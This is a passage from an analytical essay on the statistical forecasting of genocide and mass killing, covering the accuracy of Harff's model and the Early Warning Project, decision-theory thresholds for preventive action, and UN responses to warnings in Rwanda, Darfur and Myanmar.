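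Goldsmith and Butcher expected their 2016–20 list to do about as well as the first. As a rough check, the Early Warning Project's records show new mass killings in at least four countries in those years: Myanmar and the Philippines from 2016, Burkina Faso from 2019 and Ethiopia from 2020. None was on the list. This is a harsh test, because the list was meant to predict only genocide and politicide. The Philippine government's victims, for example, were people accused of using or selling drugs, who are neither a communal nor a political group. The omission of Myanmar is harder to excuse, because the International Court of Justice ruled in November 2026 that the state had committed genocide against the Rohingya. Myanmar had been sixth on the previous list.

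### Eight times too many genocides

A more basic problem is that it isn't clear what the probabilities in Harff's model refer to. A figure of 25% could be the chance that a country in crisis has a genocide at some point before the crisis ends, or the chance that it has one next year. Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned* points out that Harff described the model in both ways and that her data fit neither description.

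For crises that led to genocide, Harff used conditions in the year before the killing began. For crises that did not, she used a single year from around the start of the crisis. An analyst facing a new crisis can't select the year before the killing, because nobody yet knows which year that will be. The model also never had to distinguish a year just before a genocide from an earlier, calmer year of the same crisis, which a yearly forecast has to do.

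The mixture also distorts the probabilities. Of the 126 crises the model was fitted to, 35 (28%) had a genocide or politicide. But the 126 crises lasted more than 1,000 country-years in total, so an onset followed fewer than 3.5% of those years. Anyone who reads the model as a yearly forecast will expect about eight times too many genocides and politicides.

If the year for each peaceful case had been drawn at random, a standard correction would fix this:

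corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds of an onset / odds in the data).

The odds in Harff's data were 35 to 91, or 0.38, but the true yearly odds were about 35 to 965, or 0.036. Correcting for this means dividing the model's odds by about 10.6. For a country with all six risk factors, the odds would fall from 9.5 to about 0.9, and the probability from 90% to about 47%. Harff's 25% threshold would correspond to a yearly risk of only 3%. These figures only illustrate the size of the error because, as Hazlett notes, the correction doesn't fully work when the years were not chosen at random, and Harff's were not.

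Hazlett instead used every country's data from the year before its crisis began, so the model estimates the chance of genocide at any point in the crisis. This changed how much several warning signs mattered.

| Warning sign | Odds ratio, Harff's timing | Odds ratio, corrected timing | *p*-value, corrected timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 3.40 | 4.57 | 0.009 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.55 | 3.67 | 0.02 |
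| Prior genocide | 3.39 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| Rulers from an ethnic minority | 2.56 | 1.63 | 0.41 |

Prior genocide and minority rule each have a *p*-value above 40%, meaning that if the factor made no difference, a link at least as strong as the one observed would still appear more than 40% of the time. The model fits almost as well without them. The other two factors, upheaval and low trade, kept their predictive value.

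There have been too few genocides for this to prove that a previous genocide is irrelevant. Hazlett suggests that it may look like a weak predictor because the records start in 1955, so a country with a genocide before then counts as having had none. But if Harff's six warning signs are simply counted, a third of the score depends on two signs that may add nothing. Hazlett also found that different factors help predict whether a crisis will lead to genocide and when it will.

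### The Early Warning Project's record

The Early Warning Project's figure, that two in three onsets occur in its 30 highest-ranked countries, comes from fitting its model to earlier years and testing it on later ones. Those 30 are 18% of all countries, so the model does nearly four times better than chance, about the same improvement as the Atrocity Forecasting Project's. With roughly two onsets a year, this means that one or two of the 30 listed countries have an onset in a typical year.

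Some earlier results probably overstated the accuracy of the project's models. *A new statistical approach to assessing risks of state-led mass killing*, a 2014 account of the method, reports an average AUC in the low 0.80s for the best of its three models and in the high 0.70s for one based on Harff's work. The test split the data into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine. Unless the years are kept in order, a model in this kind of test can be fitted to data from 2005 and then tested on 2000. The project's current method avoids this problem.

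The project's first real forecasts may have been less successful than they seemed. In 2015 its leaders told The Monkey Cage that Egypt, Nigeria and South Sudan, the latest countries with new state-led mass killings, had all ranked among the highest risks beforehand. But the Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023* (2024) dates the Nigerian state's killing of suspected Boko Haram supporters to 2009. If this is the same episode, it began years before the forecast.

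Such changes are common because of how the project dates onsets. Once an armed group has killed 1,000 civilians of a targeted group within a year, the project dates the onset to the first year in which the campaign killed more than 100. In April 2020, the Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2020) reported that no mass killing had begun in 2019. Four years later, the project decided that one had begun in Burkina Faso in 2019. So a forecast can gain or lose a hit long after its period has ended.

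The Early Warning Project correctly flagged Ethiopia, but it could easily have missed it. Its *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–20* (2019) ranked Ethiopia tenth, and the government's mass killing of Tigrayans began in 2020. Ethiopia had fallen from 12th to 32nd in the previous year's ranking, and it returned to the top ten mainly because its score for men's freedom of movement dropped.

### A calibration test

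A 5% trigger relies on accurate probability estimates, and the outcome in a single country can't show whether they are accurate. For example, The Wire reported a 7.5% risk for India. If that estimate is right, there is a 92.5% chance that no mass killing will begin there by the end of 2026. If the true risk is 15%, the chance is still 85%, so the absence of a mass killing would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

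Testing many countries at once works better. The Early Warning Project published a probability for each of the top 30 in its 2022–23 edition, from 16.3% for Pakistan to 2.4% for Iran. The expected number of countries with an onset is the sum of these probabilities, which is 1.74. If the countries are independent of one another, the chance of no onset at all is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*₃₀),

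or about 16%. The same method gives the chance of any other total, and we can repeat it with every probability doubled.

| Top-30 countries with an onset, 2022–23 | Chance if the estimates are right | Chance if true risks are twice as high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 28% | 19% |
| 3 | 16% | 23% |
| 4 or more | 9% | 47% |

Even if the true risks were twice the published ones, there would be two or fewer onsets about 30% of the time. This calculation also assumes that onsets are independent, but wars spread across borders. That makes years with very few or very many onsets more likely, so the test is even weaker.

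The Early Warning Project recorded one new mass killing among its 30 highest-risk countries in 2022 and 2023. Its *State of the World 2022* found no new mass killings that year. The one onset was in Sudan, which ranked ninth with an estimated risk of 7.3%. War broke out there in April 2023, and the Rapid Support Forces began killing non-Arab civilians in Darfur. One onset is about three times as likely if the published estimates are right as if the true risks were double, which is weak evidence in favour of the estimates.

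Counting just two borderline cases differently would also reverse the result. Ethiopia (ranked fifth) and Mali (24th) both came close to being counted as having new mass killings in 2022. In Ethiopia, some sources put the number of civilians killed in the Oromia region above 1,000, but it was unclear who had carried out many of the attacks. In Mali, the army and two armed groups each killed hundreds. When in doubt, the project assumes that no new mass killing has begun. If it had counted both countries, there would have been three onsets, which is more likely if the true risks were double the published ones than if the published ones were correct.

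Counting Sudan as a new onset also required a judgement. According to the project, the Rapid Support Forces had been the main perpetrators of the state-led mass killing in Darfur since 2003. Their attacks counted as a new episode because they were now fighting the army instead of working with it. In Burkina Faso, Islamist groups killed over 1,200 civilians in 2023. The country was outside the 2022–23 top 30, so the project would have had a miss that year if it had not moved the onset back to 2019.

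The 2024–25 estimates averaged 1.6% over two years, against a historical 2.8%. The record for all countries helps to show whether they are too low. By August 2024, the project had recorded four onsets for the five years from 2019 to 2023: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan. At the historical rate there should have been about 11, and the chance of four or fewer would be about 1%. So either new mass killings have become less common or the project has yet to recognise some of them. If the count is nearly complete, the 2024–25 estimates are not too low. The average of 2–3% in the 2019–20 edition looks a little high, since it implies between three and five onsets in a period that had two.

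Killing can increase even when there are fewer onsets. The project counted 21 mass killings under way at the end of 2023, the most in twenty years. *Conflicts around the globe hit highest levels since World War II* (Akinwotu, 2026) reports the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's finding that the massacres in El Fasher, Darfur, pushed deliberate violence against civilians in Africa to its highest level since the Rwandan genocide. The project had already listed the Rapid Support Forces' campaign against non-Arab civilians in Darfur, so more killing of the same group by the same force would not count as an onset, and even a perfectly calibrated forecast of onsets could have given no warning of the El Fasher massacres.

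### When the world changes

A model is fitted to past data, so it can become less accurate as the causes of violence change. In 2020 the political scientist Drew Bowlsby and colleagues retested a well-known model of political instability. It was most accurate in 1995–2004, the period its creators used to check it, and did relatively poorly in later years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 did not fully explain the decline. Ulfelder's example assumes a model that is 80% accurate, a figure he took from the state of the art in forecasting instability. If a model's accuracy falls after publication, the list of flagged countries will contain even more false alarms than he calculated.

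The Early Warning Project's model may similarly have relied on a pattern that held for decades but no longer does. In both the 2019–20 and 2022–23 editions, an ongoing mass killing lowered a country's estimated risk of another, because few countries in the past had had two at once. But three of the four mass killings that began between 2019 and 2023, those in Ethiopia, Myanmar and Sudan, started while another was under way in the same country. Four cases are not much evidence, though, and countries with ongoing mass killings often rank high anyway for other reasons.

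Even with yearly refitting, old patterns will dominate the model's estimates for a long time, because one or two new onsets a year add little to the hundred or so since 1960. Giving recent cases more weight would let the model adapt faster, but its estimates would then depend on a handful of events.

The Early Warning Project makes bigger revisions to its model and data every five years, which makes its track record harder to interpret. *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2018–19* warns against comparing the project's estimates from 2014–16 with later ones, partly because the earlier models covered only killings by states. It would take about five separate two-year periods like 2022–23 to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true risks match the published ones or are twice as high. After those ten years, the model being tested would no longer be in use.

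### When prevention works

Prevention may have made Crisis Group's alerts about Hodeida look like false alarms, and it can also make sound probabilities look wrong. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% risk of an onset, and diplomats who read the forecast halve the risk in each one. Over many such periods, only 5% of the flagged countries would have an onset. The forecaster would seem to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, even though the estimates were right when they were made.

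Successful prevention also lowers a model's measured hit rate. If a model flags six of the nine countries where mass killings would otherwise happen, its hit rate is 67%. If governments then prevent three of those six, and nobody acts in the three countries the model missed, six mass killings happen. The model flagged only three of them, so its measured hit rate falls to 50%.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo quotes Hegre making a related point about forecasts of battle deaths: diplomacy, peacebuilding and humanitarian aid can change the course of a conflict. But forecasters can't explain every false alarm this way. Diplomats were also at work in the past cases that a model learned from, so its estimates already account for an ordinary amount of prevention. Prevention should make the estimates look too high only when there is more of it than usual.

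Yemen shows how hard it is to tell whether a warning or a preventive measure averted a mass killing. It ranked second in 2022–23, with an estimated risk of 12.9%, and no new mass killing was recorded there. A truce brokered by the UN in April 2022 had reduced civilian casualties by 60% and may well have lowered the danger. But the truce began seven months before that year's ranking came out and had expired by then, so the ranking cannot have prompted it. Even if the truce made no difference, the estimate implied an 87% chance that Yemen would avoid a new mass killing.

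In principle, researchers could test whether the high-risk label leads to action that lowers risk by comparing countries just inside the top 30 with those just outside, which have almost the same risk but no label. If the label led to a halving of a 2.4% risk, researchers would need nearly 2,000 forecasts on each side of the cutoff to detect the effect reliably. With ten countries on each side in each yearly edition, that would take almost 200 years.

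### Newer conflict forecasts

Armed conflict is more common than mass killing, so conflict forecasts are easier to test. *New Approaches to Forecasting Civil Violence and Geopolitical Crises* (Soltani, Springman and Wibbels, 2025) used machine learning and monthly data from more than 120 million news articles to predict new armed conflicts with at least 25 battle deaths. The news data include events such as arrests, purges and declarations of martial law, which yearly datasets record late or not at all.

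The first test covered the last six months of 2023, and the model achieved a perfect AUC of 1, but only one conflict began in that period, in Mali. A second test repeated the exercise over about ten years, each time fitting the model to past data and predicting the months that followed. This test included more than 60 onsets, and the AUC fell to 0.68 for forecasts three months ahead and 0.61 for six months ahead.

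The model's probabilities were worse than its ranking of countries. The researchers measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for an onset, 0 for none), so lower is better. The model scored 0.07 at three months and 0.03 at six. Onsets made up about 1% of cases, so a forecaster who said "1%" for every country every month would have scored about 0.01. The model could help analysts choose which countries to examine first, but a trigger based on its probabilities would be unsafe without recalibration.

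Soltani and colleagues' perfect score is a reason to be cautious about the Atrocity Forecasting Project's score of 0.96, which came from only two onsets. Their longer test had over 30 times as many onsets.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The quickest way to learn more would be to run the Early Warning Project's current model on every year since about 1990, using only the data available at the time, and publish the results grouped by predicted risk. Readers could then see whether countries given a 5–10% risk had a mass killing 5–10% of the time. One or two mass killings begin each year, so the test would cover around 50, easily enough to notice if the estimates were off by a factor of two. The researchers would still have chosen their variables knowing how those years turned out, so the test would probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is.

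Forecasts made in advance avoid that problem, if forecasters save the probability for every country and keep the old model running alongside any new one. Someone other than the forecasters should decide which events count and record doubtful cases as doubtful. Goldsmith and Butcher suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision with a scale of severity. Ethiopia and Mali in 2022, which were counted as non-events, would then have scored above zero.

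A fair test also compares the model with a simple baseline. Assigning every country the historical average risk would be well calibrated as long as the average held, but it wouldn't help officials choose between countries. A list of countries already at war would be harder to beat. If a model with 30 variables did no better than that list, it would add little to what officials can learn from the news.

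## How many false alarms are worth accepting

Even with a perfectly calibrated risk estimate, an official still has to decide how high the risk must be before a particular response is worthwhile. Decision theory provides a simple rule for working this out.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that a mass killing will begin if nobody acts, *L* the harm it would do, *e* the share of that harm an action would avert, and *C* the cost of the action. The official pays *C* in every case but gains *eL* only if a killing really was coming. On average, the action is worth taking when

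*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*,

which gives

threshold = *C* / (*eL*).

As an invented example, suppose *L* is 1,000 units and an action averts 10% of it, so *eL* is 100. The action is worthwhile only above a risk of 1% if it costs 1 unit, and only above 20% if it costs 20. At a risk of exactly 1%, there are 99 false alarms for each hit, and at 20% there are four. If a response costs little enough, the 1% threshold is therefore right, even though 99 false alarms per hit may sound like a sign of a broken warning system.

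No country in the Early Warning Project's 2022–23 ranking had an estimated risk as high as 20%, so the action costing 20 would not have been justified anywhere. Pakistan came closest, at 16.3%. But if the action averted 13% of the harm instead of 10%, the threshold would fall to about 15% and the action would be justified there. A small disagreement about how well an action works can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in forecasting.

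Ulfelder argues that no amount of money can repair the damage done by mass murder, which is a good reason to make *L* very large. But if *L* is infinite, the threshold is zero for every response, including invasion, and the rule no longer helps anyone choose. One way to avoid this is to count the deaths a response might cause as well as those it might prevent, since sanctions and wars also kill people. Ulfelder accepts that early warning is less useful if prevention doesn't work, if it is extremely expensive, or if responding to a crisis costs no more than preventing it.

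### Several responses, several thresholds

A government can start with cheap measures and add others as the risk rises. The table shows three packages of measures, again with invented numbers and *L* = 1,000. Each package includes the cheaper ones.

| Package | Total cost | Share of harm averted | Better than nothing above | Better than the package before it above | Countries above that level, 2022–23 |
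|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights monitors | 1 | 10% | 1% | – | At least 30 |
| Monitors and mediators | 5 | 20% | 2.5% | 4% | 18 |
| Monitors, mediators and peacekeepers | 65 | 50% | 13% | 20% | None |

(For monitors, the last column uses the 1% threshold.)

Adding mediators costs 4 more and averts another 10% of the harm, so it is worthwhile when the risk is above 4%. Adding peacekeepers costs 60 more and averts another 30%, so it is worthwhile above 20%. At Pakistan's risk of 16.3%, the package with peacekeepers would avert 81.5 units of harm on average for a cost of 65, a net gain of 16.5. Monitors and mediators alone would avert 32.6 for a cost of 5, a net gain of 27.6. An official who compared peacekeepers only with doing nothing would have mistakenly sent them.

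An inexpensive response that protects nobody can also be worthwhile if it shows officials where to act. Suppose each country in a group appears to have a 4% risk, and an action has a threshold of 10% because it costs 10 and averts a loss of 100. Without more information, the official should do nothing. But if a closer study showed that one in five of these countries has a 16% risk and the rest have a 1% risk, the official could act only in the high-risk countries. The average net gain would be 6 in each of those, or 1.2 per country studied, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than 1.2 per country.

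The Early Warning Project recommends a similar sequence, using in-depth assessments to identify where governments should adjust plans, budgets, programmes and diplomacy. Because these assessments are expensive, it advises starting with countries where the risk is relatively high and there are opportunities for prevention. The second condition amounts to requiring a large *e*. A country with a 5% risk where outsiders have influence may deserve more effort than one with a 15% risk where they have none.

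Escalating step by step takes time, though, and almost half of the genocides and politicides in Harff's data began less than a year after the wider crisis did. A government that waits for a 20% risk before it starts planning a peacekeeping mission may be too late, so it makes sense to start planning, which is cheap, at a much lower threshold.

### The tolerance implied by existing cut-offs

We can also start from the risk and use the rule to work out how much harm a response must avert. Iran ranked 30th on the Early Warning Project's 2022–23 list, with a risk of 2.4%. At that level there are about 41 false alarms for each hit, so a response is worthwhile only if the harm it would avert is at least 42 times as great as the burden of responding. A few days of an analyst's time would probably meet that test, but sanctions are much less likely to.

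The decision to include a 30th country should depend on the risk in that country. The list as a whole has fewer expected false alarms per hit, about 16, but that average includes Pakistan and Yemen, where the risk is higher. The project did not use this kind of calculation to choose its cut-off.

An older test shows how false alarms increase as a model catches more onsets. *Forecasting the onset of genocide and politicide* (Goldsmith, Butcher and colleagues, 2013) presents yearly forecasts for the whole world, from a model fitted to data from 1974–87 and tested on 1988–2003. *Genocide Forecasting for Early Warning* (Goldsmith, 2016) gives the results for 2,084 country-years.

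| | Onset | No onset |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 10 | 432 |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 1,641 |

The model caught 10 of the 11 onsets and missed only Yugoslavia in 1998, when the killing was in Kosovo. It raised 43 false alarms for each hit and flagged about 28 countries in an average year.

A much shorter list, made up of the top 5% of countries each year, would have caught six of the 11 onsets. That list contains about 104 country-years in total, or 16 false alarms per hit. Going from six hits to ten added roughly 330 false alarms, more than 80 for each extra onset. Bosnia in 1992 required the most false alarms, because the model had to flag over two-fifths of all countries that year to include it.

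The cut-off was a probability of 0.0767%. If the model's probabilities were accurate, countries just above it would produce about 1,300 false alarms for each hit. Only a response that takes almost no money or effort could be worthwhile at that level, even though the 91% hit rate looks excellent.

### Putting prices on conflict forecasts

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) applies the same reasoning to monetary costs. It uses conflict histories and over four million newspaper articles to forecast outbreaks of armed conflict a month ahead in more than 190 countries. It then looks for the cut-off that would have minimised the combined cost of conflict and intervention between January 2005 and August 2020.

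They assumed that an outbreak costs $100 billion and a month of intervention costs $1 billion. In one version, an intervention prevents 25% of the outbreaks it targets, and in the other, 5%.

| | Prevents 25% | Prevents 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the formula | 4% | 20% |
| Best cut-off in the data | 4.7% | About 20% |
| Interventions each month | About 25 | About 10 |
| Net saving over the whole period | $13 trillion | $1 trillion |

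With the more effective interventions, 16% would have come before an outbreak, or about five false alarms per hit. Less effective interventions call for a higher cut-off and fewer of them. (Neither cut-off applies directly to the Early Warning Project's estimates, which cover two years. Spread evenly, Pakistan's 16.3% is only about 0.7% a month.)

The savings are hard to believe because Mueller and Rauh count an outbreak whenever anyone dies in armed conflict after a month without such deaths. The World Bank put Syria's lost economic output at $226 billion for almost six years of civil war. Output is only part of the cost of a war, but $100 billion seems far too much for an outbreak that may kill one person. If the average outbreak cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 40% for the more effective interventions, and the less effective ones would never be worthwhile. Twenty-five interventions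 a month would cost $300 billion a year. A government with less money has to raise the threshold until it can afford to intervene in every country above it.

Some of their examples show why a simple count of errors can mislead. The model's risk estimate for Lesotho rose during the 2014 political crisis, which included gunfire and an alleged coup attempt, but the conflict data recorded no outbreak. That counts as a false alarm, even though sending a mediator would still have been worthwhile. In Tunisia and Cameroon, the estimates passed the cut-off long before violence began, so most of the months in between also count as false alarms. The model completely missed the August 2020 outbreak in Belarus.

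A later model accounts for how one conflict tends to lead to another. In *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues model a policymaker who chooses a response every quarter as a country moves between stages of risk. They assume that interventions are 10% effective and become more expensive as violence grows. For a country with Pakistan's population, building institutions at an early stage might cost $164 million a quarter. Responding to the most violent stage with mediation and a large deployment of peacekeepers would cost $9.45 billion, 58 times as much.

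Each dollar spent on prevention returned $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence. A dollar spent in countries already at the most violent stages returned $27. Mueller and colleagues conclude that governments must accept false alarms to get the full benefit of early warning.

These returns also depend on assumed costs. The model puts the value of a life at $900,000, the cost of a refugee's displacement at only $100, and the basic cost of prevention at $3 per person a year. Some evidence supports the assumed effectiveness of prevention. When governments' budget balances improved by at least 1.5% of GDP more than expected, deaths in conflict fell by about 9% compared with countries at similar risk. But funding such an improvement through grants would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya. With returns of $26 to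 $75 per dollar at the basic cost, prevention would break even at about $80 to $225 per person, so the grants would clearly be worthwhile in Chad but might not be in Libya. They would also have benefits beyond preventing violence.

The case for acting early also depends on what governments can do later. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) find in *If You Only Have a Hammer* that good ways to de-escalate a conflict reduce the incentive to prevent it. In the formula, *L* should therefore be the harm that would remain after the best available late response.

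The threshold also depends on whose losses the government counts. In *Dynamic Early Warning and Action Model*, Ruggieri, Mueller and Rauh built a model for the British Foreign Office and estimated that stronger prevention would save $26 billion a month, of which Britain would gain $630 million, or about 2.4%. If Britain paid the whole cost of an action and counted only its own gain, its threshold would be about 41 times as high. An action worth taking at a 1% risk when all gains are counted would then be worth taking only at a risk of about 41%.

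### What a false alarm costs

*C* includes more than the budget for an unnecessary mission. Money and diplomats sent to one country are unavailable to another, and Ulfelder warns that a long list spreads preventive work thinly. A government that resents a warning can also shut out observers, leaving analysts with less information about the next danger.

False alarms do the most harm when they lead to military action. The Belfer Center's *Lessons from Libya*, a policy brief based on an article by Kuperman, claims that Muammar Gaddafi's forces did not target civilians in 2011 and that NATO's intervention made the war about six times as long. If so, NATO responded to a false alarm and did great harm. But Genocide Watch counted Libya that year as a real case of extermination, so by its standard the warning was correct.

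Forecasters also worry about "crying wolf", meaning that officials may stop listening after too many false alarms. Ulfelder mentions this worry but gives no evidence of how officials react. The effect of false alarms would be difficult to infer from officials' behaviour alone, because they neglect accurate warnings too. The Early Warning Project names the killings of the Rohingya in Myanmar and of civilians in South Sudan, Ethiopia and Cameroon as cases where warnings did not lead to enough early action.

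Even a small loss of trust would matter for alerts with minor drawbacks. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that officials act on the next real warning by one percentage point. If acting on a real warning averts 100 units of harm, each false alarm adds 1 unit of expected harm. The threshold for an action whose drawbacks equal 1 unit of harm would then double, from 1% to about 2%, while the threshold for an action whose drawbacks equal 20 units would rise only from 20% to 21%. Warning fatigue is therefore mainly a reason to be sparing with public alerts. Forecasters could reduce this fatigue by giving probabilities, because an official who understands that the risk is 5% has no reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

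Governments can also lose credibility by threatening to act and then doing nothing. Kuperman notes in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* that threats become less believable when earlier ones were bluffs. A government that announces a low threshold for sending troops, and then lacks the resources to send them, may deter killers less than if it had announced nothing.

### Could the promise of help cause killing?

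The formula treats *p* as fixed, but a policy of intervening can raise *p* if Kuperman is right that the prospect of intervention encourages rebellion. He compares intervention to insurance. Drivers insured against theft may park in riskier places, and some arrange for their cars to be stolen. Similarly, he argues, some leaders of a vulnerable group take reckless risks, and others attack officials to provoke a massacre that will bring foreign intervention. Help then often arrives too late to protect civilians.

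It would not take a large effect to cancel the benefit of a weak response. If an action averts a share *e* of the harm but the expectation of it multiplies the probability of killing by *r*, the expected harm falls only if

*r* × (1 − *e*) < 1.

With *e* = 10%, an 11% increase in the probability of killing wipes out the benefit, even if the action is free. With *e* = 50%, the probability would have to double. Kuperman's argument therefore applies most strongly to responses that encourage rebels but do little to protect civilians. He thinks even verbal condemnation can raise rebels' hopes of more decisive help.

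He has good evidence that governments often kill in response to rebellion. He cites a count by Harff and Gurr in which the victims' group had challenged the state in at least 30 of 44 genocides and politicides. But those cases date from 1943 to 1988, before the emergence of the humanitarian intervention norm he criticises, so groups were evidently rebelling without it. He relies on two cases, Bosnia and Kosovo, to show that hope of rescue caused rebellions. He also accepts that interventions have saved thousands of lives and may have deterred other killings.

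One reply is that if governments also expect foreigners to help the rebels, they should offer the rebels better terms, so the promise of intervention would change the settlement without making violence more likely. Kuperman answers that governments may misjudge the threat, may want to frighten other groups out of rebelling, or may try to finish the killing before help arrives. Bílková, in *Some Caution, Please*, objects that intervention differs from insurance in important ways. For example, insurers worry about what customers do unseen, but an armed rebellion is rarely hidden. She proposes redefining moral hazard to fit intervention.

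Refusing to intervene can also cause violence, because a government that expects no foreign response has less reason to hold back. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) calls this "insufficient deterrence." In the paper's model, the best policy may sometimes be to intervene at random, since certainty that outsiders will or won't intervene can encourage one side to attack. This is a reason not to publish a trigger for military action, although a government could hardly defend choosing at random whom to protect.

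The type of intervention probably matters more than whether there is one. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, uses a game-theoretic model inspired by Syria's civil war to compare two approaches. One is to create a military balance so that both sides have to negotiate, which in the model leads the government to commit more atrocities. The other is to penalize the killing of civilians and reduce what the killers gain from it. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* similarly finds, in another model, that making war less destructive for everyone makes conflict more likely. These theoretical results depend on how the models describe each side's choices, but they suggest setting a higher threshold for arming rebels than for penalizing whoever kills civilians.

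### Measuring the missing numbers

Forecasters have worked much harder on *p* than anyone has on *e*, although the same percentage error in either affects the decision equally. Mueller and Rauh write that nobody currently quantifies prevention efforts. Governments could start by recording what they did after each warning, what it cost and what they expected it to achieve.

Mass killings are too rare for experiments on whole countries, but funders could test cheap responses on smaller outbreaks of violence. If they could afford mediators for only half of the districts at similar risk, they could choose those districts by lottery and compare violence in the two halves. This would show whether a 10% reduction is realistic for local violence, though not whether the same methods would stop an army.

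To test for warning fatigue, researchers could show officials different records of hits and false alarms, then give them all the same new warning and ask what they would do. Records of real decisions would be better evidence, if they showed how serious each warning was and which other crises officials were dealing with at the time. To test Kuperman's argument, researchers would need evidence of what leaders of threatened groups expected before deciding whether to rebel, including leaders who chose not to. Studying only groups that rebelled and then suffered massacres can't show how often the hope of foreign help changed that decision.

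## Do warnings lead to action?

Most accounts of failed prevention blame governments that knew of the danger and did nothing. Woocher found in a 2007 review that most analysts considered early warning adequate, if imperfect, and attributed failures to other causes. McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) accept that weak analysis contributed to the UN's failures in Rwanda and Darfur, but they blame a lack of political will for its more recent ones.

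Woocher thought early warning was working less well than his colleagues believed. Analysts could say little about when killing would start, and the offices that issued warnings had no reliable way to reach decision-makers. Even if a forecast was correct, officials might have no way to act on it. Of the six risk factors in Harff's model, two describe a country's past and three describe its rulers. Outsiders can seldom change rulers quickly except by overthrowing them.

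The political scientist Christoph Meyer and colleagues including Chiara De Franco also object to blaming inaction on politicians who don't listen. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, so its success depends partly on who sends it, what it says and whether the recipient can use it. Many warnings fail to persuade because they are vague, arrive late, go to the wrong person or propose no feasible action.

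Better forecasts will save few lives if the problem is that ministers lack the will to act, in which case campaigners should put pressure on them instead. But if the problem is the warnings themselves, analysts could achieve more with the current ministers by giving them better warnings.

### Four warnings at the UN

In January 1994 an informant told Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda, that a militia was training to kill Tutsi and hiding weapons. Dallaire cabled the UN's peacekeeping department in New York and asked to seize the weapons. Officials refused because they thought a raid would exceed the mission's mandate, and they did not pass the decision to the Security Council. McLoughlin and colleagues blame the lack of any procedure for analysing the risk of genocide. But a better analysis might not have changed the officials' minds, because the cable was already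 specific and proposed something Dallaire's troops could try, and the officials had just seen a UN mission in Somalia end in disaster.

In 2003, governments knew more than the UN did about the violence in Darfur. When Mukesh Kapila, the UN's coordinator in Sudan, tried to alert them about six months into the conflict, he found that they already had extensive intelligence on destroyed villages. They told him "not to rock the boat" because they were trying to end Sudan's separate war in the south. The UN also made it easier for them to avoid acting by describing Darfur in conflicting ways. Its humanitarian office called it an urgent political crisis, while its political department called it ordinary tribal violence, and American and British officials adopted the milder description.

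McLoughlin and colleagues' best evidence comes from comparing Côte d'Ivoire with Ethiopia. In December 2010, after President Laurent Gbagbo refused to accept his election defeat, the UN's special advisers on genocide prevention and the responsibility to protect warned of incitement and of reports that opponents' homes had been marked by ethnicity. In January the Secretary-General asked the Security Council for 2,000 more peacekeepers, and the Council agreed that month. In Ethiopia, UN offices had tracked rising tension since 2018, yet the Council barely discussed the war that began in Tigray in 2020.

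The two warnings differed in quality, though. The advisers' statement on Ethiopia came out on 12 November 2020, nine days after the fighting began. In Côte d'Ivoire the UN already had peacekeepers in the country, so the Secretary-General could ask for a specific number of troops. The UN had no comparable force to reinforce in Tigray. But Crisis Group had issued its own alert about Tigray before the war, so governments can't claim they were unaware of the risk. The response in Côte d'Ivoire was also only a partial success, since about 3,000 people died in the crisis.

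Governments are also partly responsible for the quality of the UN's warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union both disliked the UN's first early-warning office, which opened in the late 1980s and closed in 1992. A 2006 review found that desk officers in the political department had about 18 minutes a day to monitor each country. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon then asked for 96 more posts, and the General Assembly approved 49. A warning can therefore be weak because governments lacked the political will to support the UN's monitoring several years earlier.

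### Myanmar: nobody settled the argument

The UN had ample warning before the Myanmar army attacked the Rohingya in August 2017. The army had already driven tens of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh after an armed group attacked border posts in October 2016. On 3 February 2017 the UN human rights office reported, based on interviews with refugees, that soldiers had very likely committed crimes against humanity. That spring a consultant's report for the UN's team in Myanmar predicted that the army would respond to further attacks with heavy-handed and indiscriminate force, and called for serious contingency planning. The Guardian later quoted sources who said the UN's leadership in the country had suppressed the consultant's report.

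UN officials disagreed about what to do with this information. Some, including the resident coordinator, who was the UN's most senior official in Myanmar, favoured quiet diplomacy, partly to protect development work and access for aid. Human rights officials wanted to criticise the government publicly. In his 2019 inquiry for the UN, Gert Rosenthal, a former foreign minister of Guatemala, described a systemic failure. He found that even the organisation's most senior leaders had no common strategy, that headquarters had received mixed and incomplete reports from the field, and that the Security Council had given the Secretariat too little support.

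The armed group attacked again on 25 August, and the army began its "clearance operations". On 2 September Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to the Security Council. The Council adopted a formal statement on 6 November, after more than 600,000 people had fled. China had opposed a binding resolution.

Rosenthal's findings partly support both explanations. Better-organised officials could have sent the Council one clear message in the spring, but China would probably still have blocked strong measures. However, the UN could have done more on its own, because its staff did not need China's permission to publish their concerns or prepare for refugees. In a joint letter published by Human Rights Watch (2019), 16 organisations wrote that the UN had failed even to draw attention to the violence.

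The UN had created a procedure for this kind of dispute in 2013, when Ban launched Human Rights Up Front. The initiative brought departments together every quarter to review countries at risk, and it led to regular Security Council briefings on emerging crises. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, the reviews later became monthly, but the briefings stopped, so staff lost a routine way of reaching governments.

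### Burundi: a possible success

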